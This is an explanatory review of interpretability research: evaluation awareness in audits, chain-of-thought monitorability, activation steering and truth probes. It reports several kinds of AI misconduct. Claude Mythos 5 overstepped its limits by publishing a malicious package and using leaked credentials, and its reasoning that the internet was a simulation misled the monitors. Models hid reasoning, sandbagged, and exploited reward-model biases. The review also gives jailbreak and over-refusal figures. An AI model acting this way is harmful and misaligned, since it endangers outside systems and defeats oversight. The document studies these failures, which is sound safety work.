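An investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed transcripts from behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected evaluation awareness to a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little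 idea of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The scores cannot show this, because a judge can find a plausible link between a reading and a choice without establishing that one caused the other. To test that, someone would have to edit the activations, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

OpenAI's models show a similar trend in their written reasoning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found Astra mentioned being in a test in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. GPT-5.5 had done so in 28% at the high setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of its alignment. These figures count only what the models wrote, so they would miss cases where a model recognised a test without saying so.

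### Other things models leave out

The word lists from the Jacobian lens (J-lens) provide similar evidence. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes safety tests in which "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the lists while a model was planning, even when its output didn't make the plan explicit. In another case, the lists showed that Sonnet 4.5 had recognised a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in search results to take control of the model.

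The lists sometimes also included "fake" and "fictional" during tests. When the researchers removed these representations, models sometimes showed malicious tendencies that had not been visible before. This agrees with the Sonnet 4.5 audit, but the objections to that audit apply here too, as do Nanda's doubts about removing words in experiments with long answers. "Fictional" also appeared when a model played a character other than Claude, so the word is not specific to tests.

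The researchers also examined two models trained to misbehave. One exploited the biases of reward models, and its lists included "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and its lists included "secretly" and "trick". The researchers knew which words mattered because they knew what each model had learned. An auditor without that knowledge would have to pick the important words out from many others. Auditors faced a harder version of this task in the hidden-motive game, where most attempts failed even with NLAs.

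### Readings from real security incidents

In 2026, Anthropic used these tools to investigate incidents in which several Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation.

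When Anthropic first reported the incidents in July, it largely accepted this explanation. In September, it acknowledged that the model's own statements had not been enough to support confident claims about the model's beliefs.

Most of the evidence for this change of view came from behaviour. The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. The original model had clearly done so for about 1%. When the investigators asked the model whether its actions could cause real harm, it said yes 27% of the time if they described the answer as private, and 13% otherwise. They also replayed the moment before it committed to the upload, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted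 outside the exercise about 45% of the time. It gave up its original route to the upload only when it received an unambiguous message that the system was live.

Readings of the activations added some weaker evidence:

- Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), NLA descriptions indicated that something was real, although the nearby text did not question the simulation.
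- A second tool, the template lens, compares an activation with the average activation before a given word. Words of doubt such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of token positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text.
- NLA descriptions of 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless (4%) repeatedly suggested rationalisation, for example by describing the model as building a justification for continuing.

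Each of these has an innocent explanation. The model that writes NLA descriptions receives an activation without the transcript that led up to it. It may have judged the evidence afresh, much as the separate copies did, so "real" could be its own conclusion rather than a belief Mythos 5 held during the incident. The difference in words of doubt is small. Anthropic points out that a phrase about building a justification may simply describe the answer, since Mythos 5 was arguing that it was in a simulation.

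The investigators also compared answers from a second model, an unreleased one used for research. They asked it whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 210 answers it said no but carried on anyway, and 10 of these showed the same signs of rationalisation. The investigators found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This difference does not rule out the innocent explanation, because a model that stops has no reason to justify continuing. The readings showed no sign that the model was hiding doubts, except at one point in the original transcript, where it kept finding reasons to continue after establishing that its internet access was real.

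Anthropic considers the readings of Mythos 5 inconclusive by themselves. The readings raised the possibility that the model had doubts it didn't write down, but even without them the investigators had good evidence that its reasoning was biased.

The incidents also support the third premise in another, stronger way. Anthropic tested whether the monitors it uses to review written reasoning after the fact would have caught the incidents. These monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated. Monitors that check for dangerous actions in real time reliably caught the same behaviour. A model's reasoning can therefore mislead a monitor even if the model is not trying to deceive anybody.

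### When written reasoning reveals less

In March 2026, OpenAI judged that models' reasoning was generally interpretable and easy to monitor. By September, it was reporting a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI measures this by asking a second model to work out facts about Astra's behaviour from its reasoning, such as whether a hint influenced its answer or whether it cheated on a coding task. For most lengths of reasoning, the second model did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

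Much of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and it frequently left out the evidence the monitor needed. Astra can also do much more without written reasoning than earlier models. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at length, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, a change to the task influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent explanation.

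Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models questions and instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for GPT-5.5. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. OpenAI has not established why this control increased, but is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise Astra's reasoning during training.

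Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a fraction of the company's training runs accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. A model that learned to hide its reasoning might still represent it in its activations, which is why OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

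Even so, there is a good case for reading the text first. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. This remained true in the tests on Astra. When OpenAI instructed Astra to commit sabotage and hide it, a sensitive monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra could use unrelated text to conceal the reasoning needed for a difficult task.

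Text is also easier to interpret, and reading it takes far fewer resources than generating NLA descriptions. In the incident investigation, Anthropic most trusted its models' written reasoning and their answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The Sonnet 4.5 audit focused on evaluation awareness partly because Claude had been mentioning tests increasingly often.

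Probes would cost less than a text monitor, but only for properties that developers have already labelled. Text is least useful when a model writes little or no reasoning, because a text monitor can then judge only the model's actions. OpenAI expects actions alone to expose many kinds of severe misbehaviour. Actions reveal much less about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, because the result can look the same as an honest failure.

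## Changing behaviour by steering

When developers find a problem in a model, they can block its answers, retrain it, or steer it by editing its activations while it runs. The fourth premise is that such edits change behaviour as intended, with acceptable drawbacks.

### Adding, removing and steering on a condition

The most common edit adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv

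The number α sets the strength, and a negative α subtracts the direction. This edit makes the same change to every activation.

Removing a direction is the ablation described earlier, h′ = h − (v · h)v, where v has length 1. The size of this change depends on how far the activation h already lies along v.

Conditional steering makes an edit only if a probe's score s(h) exceeds a threshold τ:

h′ = h + αv if s(h) > τ; otherwise h′ = h

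In the earlier probe example, harmful requests averaged (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1), so the direction between them was (2, 0). The probe flagged a request with the activation (2.6, 4). Subtracting half of the direction gives (1.6, 4), which is on the harmless side of the midpoint. Removing the whole first component gives (0, 4). Its first component is now below the harmless average of 1, so later layers receive an unusually low value even for a harmless request. Neither edit changes the second component, which is still far from the average of either group.

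Subtracting half the direction from every activation would also change a typical harmless request from (1, 1) to (0, 1). Editing only the requests that the probe flags prevents this. The harmless request scores −2, so its activation stays the same, while the flagged request scores 1.2 and gets the edit. However, if the probe misclassifies a request, this method edits a harmless one or misses one it should edit.

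A developer can also vary the steering strength with the input, though the gain may be small. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 84.0% on commonsense and mathematics questions with adaptive strength, compared with 83.0% with fixed strength.

### Choosing the examples, layer and strength

In 2023 Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which takes its direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Later that year, Rimsky and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which averages over many pairs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, describe the procedure. Each prompt contains a question and two possible answers, labelled A and B, only one of which shows the trait. The researcher records the activation at the answer letter for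 each choice and averages the differences:

v = average of [h(answer with the trait) − h(answer without it)]

The researcher also randomises which letter goes with the trait. Otherwise the vector would partly represent the difference between "A" and "B".

The average difference between paired activations is a good summary only if the differences are similar from pair to pair. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering worked more reliably when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when activations with the trait were clearly separated from those without it. A developer can check both conditions before steering a model.

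As with probes, researchers usually choose the layer by trying many. Tan and colleagues found that about the same layer worked best for most traits, and used layer 13 in Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 in Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat.

Steering that is too weak changes nothing, while steering that is too strong makes the text irrelevant or incoherent. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, that answers followed the user's instruction less well with each increase in strength, whichever method they used. When they steered at earlier layers, even the concept they were trying to add became less apparent beyond a certain strength.

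### Persona vectors

In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, from which an automated process produces two contrasting groups of examples. The vector is the difference between the groups' average activations. Developers can measure activations along the vector to monitor a model's character, or subtract it to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced.

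Developers can also add a trait's vector to the model's activations during training, which researchers call preventative steering. Suppose a company has to fine-tune a model on useful text that happens to be sycophantic. Training would normally adjust the weights until the model produced sycophantic activations. If the company adds the sycophancy vector throughout training, the activations are already sycophantic, so the weights don't need to change as much to produce them. The company stops adding the vector before it releases the model.

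*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested this with data chosen to teach unwanted traits. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of answers showing the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering kept the answers coherent but only partly suppressed the trait. Subtracting the vector at run time reduced the trait to below 6%, with coherence above 89%, in every case except hallucination in a Llama model, where coherence fell to 40%. These results don't show which method is better, because the run-time test used the original models, which had much less of each trait to suppress. Each result also comes from a single run.

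*VSPO* (2026) combines steering with reinforcement learning. During training, steering makes the model's answers vary more along a chosen trait, and reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded answers more likely. The aim is for the change to last without the steering vector.

Steering against a persona vector labelled "sycophancy" may not make a model much more likely to challenge users who need it. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), such steering raised the rate of warranted pushback only from 16% to 20%. A direction built from examples of constructive pushback raised it to 39%, but also raised the rate of unwarranted pushback from 1% to 5%.

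### Steering compared with preference training

Guan and colleagues, whose comparison of probes with text monitors appeared earlier, also compared steering with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train models on preferences. Each training example has a preferred answer, y₊, and a rejected one, y₋. If p is the probability that the model gives to an answer and p₀ is the probability it gave before training, the loss is:

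loss = −log σ(β[log(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − log(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋))])

Training reduces the loss by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The constant β controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

The researchers applied DPO and three steering methods to two Qwen models (1.5 and 14 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B. Contrastive activation addition and probe-based steering each add a fixed direction. Flow-based steering learns a function that calculates a different change for each activation, and applies that change in three small steps. All the methods used the same number of examples.

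The table gives the average attack success rate for two types of jailbreak and the share of harmless requests that the models refused. In each cell, the second number is the result after further fine-tuning on 20,000 harmless examples.

| Method | Attack A | Attack B | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.411 → 0.735 | 0.288 → 0.394 | 0.205 → 0.169 |
| DPO | 0.027 → 0.436 | 0.017 → 0.149 | 0.277 → 0.175 |
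| Contrastive addition | 0.407 → 0.739 | 0.291 → 0.398 | 0.217 → 0.164 |
| Probe-based | 0.409 → 0.735 | 0.289 → 0.391 | 0.203 → 0.164 |
| Flow-based | 0.308 → 0.602 | 0.198 → 0.358 | 0.281 → 0.308 |

Before the further fine-tuning, DPO prevented nearly all the attacks, flow-based steering prevented about a quarter to a third of those that would have succeeded, and the two fixed directions did almost nothing.

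Strengthening the fixed directions did not reliably help. Guan and colleagues later tried strengths up to four times as high. On the 14B model, contrastive addition still did not help. On the 1.5B model, it lowered attack success from 0.606 to 0.514 at the best layer. On Llama, at one layer, the vector meant to make the model safer raised attack success from 0.388 to 0.618, and the model also refused fewer harmless requests. The effect of flow-based steering also depended on the layer. In this test, attacks on the 14B model succeeded about 32% of the time without steering. With steering at a high strength, they succeeded 48% of the time at layer 24 and 17% at layer 31.

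The averages for over-refusal and capability mostly reflect the smallest model. DPO raised that model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 48% to 69%, and flow-based steering raised it to 63%. On the two larger models, neither method changed the rate by more than about four percentage points. Flow-based steering also lowered the smallest model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 0.576 to 0.432, while the larger models' scores barely changed. On average, flow-based steering had little effect on mathematics scores and slightly improved coding scores.

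Later fine-tuning weakened DPO's protection the most, though attacks still succeeded less often than with any other method. On the 14B model, the success rate of Attack A rose from 0.067 to 0.869, nearly as high as on the untreated model after the same fine-tuning, while on Llama it rose only from 0 to 0.029. Flow-based steering was no more dependable, since fine-tuning Llama lowered attack success from 0.153 to 0.099 with steering at layer 16 but raised it from 0.077 to 0.712 with steering at layer 8. The researchers reused the steering they had built for the original models, and rebuilding it after fine-tuning might have given better results.

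Flow-based steering did best when data was scarce. These are the success rates of Attack B on the 1.5B model, which were 0.349 without treatment, for different numbers of carefully filtered training pairs:

| Pairs | DPO | Flow-based |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.339 | 0.318 |
| 200 | 0.335 | 0.274 |
| 500 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
| 1,000 | 0.240 | 0.263 |
| 2,000 | 0.128 | 0.269 |
| 5,406 | 0.003 | 0.256 |

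The quality of the pairs mattered more than their number for flow-based steering. With all 63,094 unfiltered pairs it gave no protection (0.353), while DPO reached 0.099. The comparison at small sizes may be slightly unfair to DPO, because the researchers kept the training recipe fixed and a smaller dataset therefore meant fewer training steps. DPO might have done better with more passes over the same 200 pairs.

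One supposed advantage of steering is that a developer can target one kind of harm. Guan and colleagues tested this by training each method on cybercrime examples alone. On the 14B model, the success rate for cybercrime requests was 0.373 without treatment. It rose to 0.383 with DPO and 0.428 with flow-based steering. Training on general safety examples instead lowered it to 0.259 with DPO and 0.323 with flow-based steering, although there were about twice as many of those examples.

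### Steering compared with prompting

Developers can often change a model's behaviour just by telling it what to do. To compare steering with this simpler method, Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two Gemma models from Google. For each concept, a method had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

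score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

This formula penalises uneven scores. For example, 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any measure makes the overall score zero, so fluent text about the bridge gets no credit if it ignores the question.

The researchers also tested how well the same methods detected concepts in text. The table includes LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and ReFT-r1, which the researchers designed. ReFT-r1 learns one direction for both detection and steering, and adds more of that direction when detection scores are higher.

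| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting steered best, and its lead over ReFT-r1 was much larger on the bigger model. The probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. This fits the earlier point that the best direction for measuring a concept can differ from the best one to add to the activations.

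The same distinction explains part of the autoencoder's poor result. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that most autoencoder features either respond to a concept in the input or push the output towards it, and few do both. The usual labels describe only what a feature responds to. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the autoencoder's score. *Steering LLMs?* labelled features by matching them to the tags users give their posts on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Its autoencoders did about as well as LoRA but worse than prompting. The paper describes steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful in research than in production.

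Later steering methods have narrowed the gap with prompting and sometimes closed it. A prompt works by changing activations, so *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained a steering method to imitate those changes. The method beat prompting on both AxBench subsets tested, although on the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the question. Combining steering with a prompt made models follow instructions better than the prompt alone did, but it made some models somewhat less coherent.

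*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) suggests that the best method depends on the goal. Its new steering method outscored earlier ones on AxBench by 48–70%, but prompting still scored higher. On tests of personality, emotion and truthfulness, the new method beat prompting on all three models.

AxBench mostly tests whether a model can bring up a topic, which is easy to request in words and which models learn to do in ordinary training. A particular temperament may be harder to produce with a prompt. AxBench also doesn't test whether users can override the developer's instructions, so a high score for prompting doesn't show that a prompt is secure.

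Steering can also reduce fluency outside this benchmark. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested several kinds of edit on four models in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They deliberately made the task easy by using 210 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a favourite joke, that could fit almost any added topic. Even so, the edits often made the text less coherent, and prompting did better.

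### Why steering can backfire

An average improvement can hide failures on individual questions. Suppose a vector raises a model's honesty score by 2 points on each of 60 questions and lowers it by 1 point on each of 40 others. The average gain is 0.8 points, yet the vector makes the model less honest on 40% of the questions.

Tan and colleagues looked for such failures in 40 datasets covering different traits. They tested each question at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, measured how much the model preferred the answer showing the trait, and fitted a line to the results. A negative slope means that steering backfired on that question. This happened on some questions in every dataset, and on almost half the questions in several.

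Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. For some traits, steering worked much better when the intended answer was labelled B than when it was labelled A. For others, it mattered whether the intended answer was "Yes" or "No". Balancing these labels in the training examples did not remove the problem. Much of the variation remained unexplained. Some traits hardly responded to steering, possibly because the model does not represent them along a single direction.

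Steering vectors usually still worked when the surrounding prompt changed, but less well on average. They transferred best between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a problem for developers, who mainly want steering for situations where the model's usual behaviour is wrong.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, proposed a geometric explanation. They defined a loss L that is low when the steered model gives a high probability to a first word typical of the desired behaviour, such as the "I" of "I can't help with that". They then measured how sharply the loss curves as the steering vector v changes. The steering Hessian is a table of these curvatures, with one entry for each pair of components of v:

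Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L / ∂vᵢ∂vⱼ

The directions of greatest curvature are called sharp. Later layers turn a small change in the activation along a sharp direction into a large change in the output, and the effect varies erratically from one input to another.

Suppose that a steering vector has length 10 and that 3% of its squared length lies along a sharp direction. The sharp part then has length 10 × √0.03, or about 1.7, and the rest has length 9.8. If each unit of the rest moves the output 0.1 the right way, the rest contributes about +1. If each unit of the sharp part moves the output by 2, but the right way on some inputs and the wrong way on others, the sharp part contributes about +3.5 or −3.5. The total is then +4.5 or −2.5, so whether steering works on a given input depends on a small part of the vector.

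The proposed remedy is to subtract that part. If e₁ to eₖ are the k sharpest directions, each of length 1, the cleaned vector is:

v_cleaned = v − (e₁ · v)e₁ − … − (eₖ · v)eₖ

Azizi and colleagues used 15 directions on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The sharp part made up about 1–5% of each vector's squared length. In tests of sentiment, sycophancy and refusal, the cleaned vector did better than the original in all 25 comparisons. The largest differences came from vectors meant to strengthen refusal of harmful requests:

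| Share of harmful requests refused | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 78% | 62% |
| Original vector | 36–44% | 24–52% |
| Cleaned vector | 88–98% | 74–76% |

The original vectors made both models refuse less often, as the stronger vectors of Guan and colleagues did on Llama. Reversing the vector's sign did not fully fix this. In one case, the model refused 68% of the time with the reversed vector and 98% with the cleaned one.

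These results are good evidence that the correction helps, but weaker evidence for the explanation. Steering along the sharp part alone gave the wrong result on 53–100% of inputs, but random directions did so on 60–86% in most conditions, so these rates don't show that sharp directions are especially harmful. Each refusal figure comes from only 50 answers, which the researchers scored mainly by looking for key phrases. On the third model, Mistral-7B, the refusal rate without steering was 12% by this method but 52% when a language model judged the answers. Nobody has yet shown that the correction would make fixed directions competitive with DPO.

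### Steering several traits at once

A developer may want a model to be honest, cautious and unbiased at the same time. In *Enhancing Multiple Dimensions of Trustworthiness in LLMs via Sparse Activation Control*, Xiao, Wan and colleagues (2024) tried to improve three behaviours of Llama2-13b-Chat: correcting false assumptions in a question, declining to take sides on matters of preference, and answering harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

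| | Corrects false assumption | Stays neutral | Answers harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 76.6% | 10.8% | 67.0% |
| One behaviour steered at a time | 90.4% | 39.2% | 95.0% |
| All three, with averaged directions | 72.6% | 5.0% | 61.0% |
| All three, through separate attention heads | 86.1% | 53.8% | 88.5% |

Each direction worked well alone, but their average was worse than no steering. Averaging three directions weakens each one, which would explain a smaller benefit but not a loss. The goals also conflict, because staying neutral often means declining to answer, while the third behaviour requires declining less often.

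Xiao and colleagues reduced the conflict by editing different parts of the model for different behaviours. The attention part of each layer contains many heads, which work in parallel. The researchers found the heads that mattered for a behaviour by using a form of activation patching on one head at a time, with pairs of prompts that differed only slightly, such as "stop" instead of "kill". The two behaviours that involve declining to answer shared seven heads, or 14%, and shared only two with correcting false assumptions. The method also replaced the single direction with a more detailed description of each head's activations, which probably accounts for some of the improvement in neutrality.

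Whether persona vectors interfere with each other may depend on the traits. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), they interfered destructively only when the model needed steering to show both traits. Traits that it already showed by default remained stable. *PERSONA* (2026), which combines vectors for five dimensions of personality, limits the strength of each, ignores small adjustments and scales all the vectors to the same length. These precautions keep the combined edit from becoming too large, but they don't stop the directions from overlapping.

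### Where steering is useful

Given these results, a developer with thousands of good examples has little reason to choose steering over preference training as the main way to make a model refuse harmful requests. Flow-based steering is worth testing if the developer has only a few hundred examples, and a developer who already has a good prompt can try combining it with a steering vector.

Steering is also quick to reverse, because setting α to zero restores the original model. An operator can use different strengths for different conversations without storing several versions of the model. This makes steering useful as a temporary fix, for example while engineers prepare better training data. LoRA's added weights can be detached too, but the developer has to train them first, while a simple steering vector only requires recording activations and averaging them. A prompt is just as easy to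 withdraw, so being easy to reverse is most useful for traits that are hard to describe in words.

The case for steering is stronger when it is used as an experimental tool, because it can show that a representation affects behaviour even if it doesn't outperform prompting. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, for example, subtracting representations of being tested led to some misbehaviour. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, used steering to study why models fine-tuned to write insecure code can start to misbehave on unrelated tasks.

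Syed trained four small models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, then gave them 115 prompts unrelated to coding and counted the answers that contained code. For each model, the steering direction was its average activations after training minus its average activations before training. Subtracting this direction reduced the count from 70 to 32 in a Qwen model, 83 to 32 in a Llama model, 55 to 17 in a Ministral model and 49 to 28 in a Gemma model. In the first three, random directions of equal length had almost no effect, so the reduction was specific to the steering direction. Gemma's result was less clear because one random direction also had a substantial effect.

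Syed translated a direction from one model into the activation space of another, and subtracting it removed unwanted code from as many as 46 answers. The same controls, random or unrelated directions, worked about as well, so the result is weak evidence that the models shared a representation of the problem. They may simply have been sensitive to any disturbance there. The experiment also measured only unwanted code, a mild symptom, and does not show that subtracting the direction would prevent deception or other serious misbehaviour.

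## Do models represent truth, and can editing make them more truthful?

Steering can change a model's manner, such as how often it refuses or flatters. Making a model truthful is harder, because a true answer also depends on facts that the model may lack. Researchers have still looked for directions that separate true statements from false ones, and have tried moving activations along these directions to reduce hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or unsupported).

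### Truth, confidence and knowledge

A probe that seems to detect truth may be tracking any of four properties:

- **Truth** is whether a statement matches the world.
- **Represented truth** is whether the model's activations mark the statement as true. A model that has learned a common misconception may represent it as true.
- **Confidence** is how much probability the model gives to its answer.
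- **Knowledge** is whether the model can give the right answer however the question is worded.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 on, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. The model makes up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things. If somebody labelled its answers true or false, the same probe would therefore look like a good detector of false answers, even though it detects whether the question is about something invented.

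But the probe may only be tracking how familiar a name is. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false, yet both names are familiar, so a probe that tracks familiarity would probably miss the error, and it might flag a correct answer about an obscure island. Galeone and colleagues found that a single attention head separated obscure real things from well-known ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993), which suggests that the model tracks familiarity. The length of the name's initial vector alone, before any layer had processed it, was enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly.

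### Detecting factual errors

Early truth probes often did well on one dataset and poorly on another. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, list several reports of this. For example, Orgad and colleagues (2024) found limited transfer between datasets, and Haller and colleagues (2025) found that paraphrases and typos could disrupt the probes. One likely cause is that probes learn surface cues. If a model's wrong answers in one dataset tend to be long, a probe can score well by detecting length, but it will fail on a dataset where wrong answers are short.

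Bhandari and colleagues designed their training labels to remove such cues. They asked three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and sampled 32 answers to each. They then added the word "True" or "False" after the answer and trained a probe to detect whether that word was appropriate:

| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | Agrees |
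| Correct | False | Disagrees |
| Wrong | True | Disagrees |
| Wrong | False | Agrees |

The four classes are equally common, so an appropriate word follows each kind of answer, long or short, half the time. Neither the answer's length nor the added word alone predicts whether the word is appropriate.

The researchers compared this with ordinary training, in which a probe reads the last token of the answer and learns to predict whether the answer is correct. Both kinds of probe were small neural networks that learned only from TriviaQA. HaluEval and PopQA are other sets of factual questions, and PopQA asks about rarer subjects. The table gives AUROCs for ordinary labels, then for four-class labels:

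| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.65 / 0.74 | 0.54 / 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.75 / 0.69 | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.64 / 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.62 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.57 |

The four-class probes did better in five of the six tests on new datasets, even though two of them did worse on TriviaQA. We would expect this if ordinary probes rely partly on cues specific to TriviaQA. The four-class probes are still weak detectors, since an AUROC of 0.68 means that the probe ranks about a third of pairs wrongly.

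Surface cues could also predict the new labels, as Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge. If long answers are usually wrong, "False" is usually appropriate after a long answer and "True" after a short one. The length and the word together then predict the label, though neither does alone. A small neural network can learn that combination, but a linear probe can do so only if the model has already computed it. The transfer to new datasets makes cues specific to TriviaQA an unlikely explanation, but all three datasets could share some cues.

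The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, which may explain part of the difference. When the researchers left out the added word and applied the four-class probes to the end of the answer, they still worked on Gemma (0.70) but not on the other two models.

The signal in Gemma seems to span more than one direction. When Bhandari and colleagues kept only the 16 directions along which the activations varied most, a retrained probe retained about three-quarters of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA and HaluEval, but none on PopQA. It needed about 256 directions to maintain its performance on PopQA. A researcher who tested only on TriviaQA could wrongly conclude that a few directions capture truth in general.

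#### Invented details in long answers

A long answer can mix correct and invented details, so a single score for the whole answer is of little use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details by scoring each token as the model writes it. To label the training data, Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each detail and judged whether the evidence supported it.

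The researchers compared their probes with measures of uncertainty. Token entropy is high when the model gives similar probabilities to many next tokens. Semantic entropy is high when repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | Long answers, AUROC | Invented details caught at a 10% false positive rate | Short trivia answers, AUROC |
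|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

The LoRA weights are in the layers before the probe, so they can also change the model's answers, but a penalty during training can keep the change very small.

Probes trained on long answers also worked well on short ones, but probes trained only on short answers, which most earlier work had used, scored about 0.10 lower on long answers. The long-answer probes also detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.88, so they respond to more than unfamiliar names.

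The labels were noisy. In a test with planted errors, the labelling process missed about 19% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged details. The probes can also miss a false relation between two real things, such as a real book credited to the wrong author.

A probe on one model could detect invented details in another model's text almost as well as in text the first model wrote, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Much of the signal is therefore available to any model that reads the text, not just the one that wrote it. A larger model reading the text could give the same warning, but would use more compute.

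Obeso and colleagues also made models stop and answer "I don't know" whenever a token's score crossed a threshold. Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% of questions in a difficult factual test and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping early raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered, but to reduce hallucinations meaningfully, it lost about half of its correct answers. The researchers consider this too large a loss for real use.

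#### Comparison with output confidence

On short answers, a model's output probabilities can be a better guide than a probe. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, asked seven small models 500 TriviaQA questions each. They compared linear probes with a simple confidence score, based on the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer:

| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
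|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

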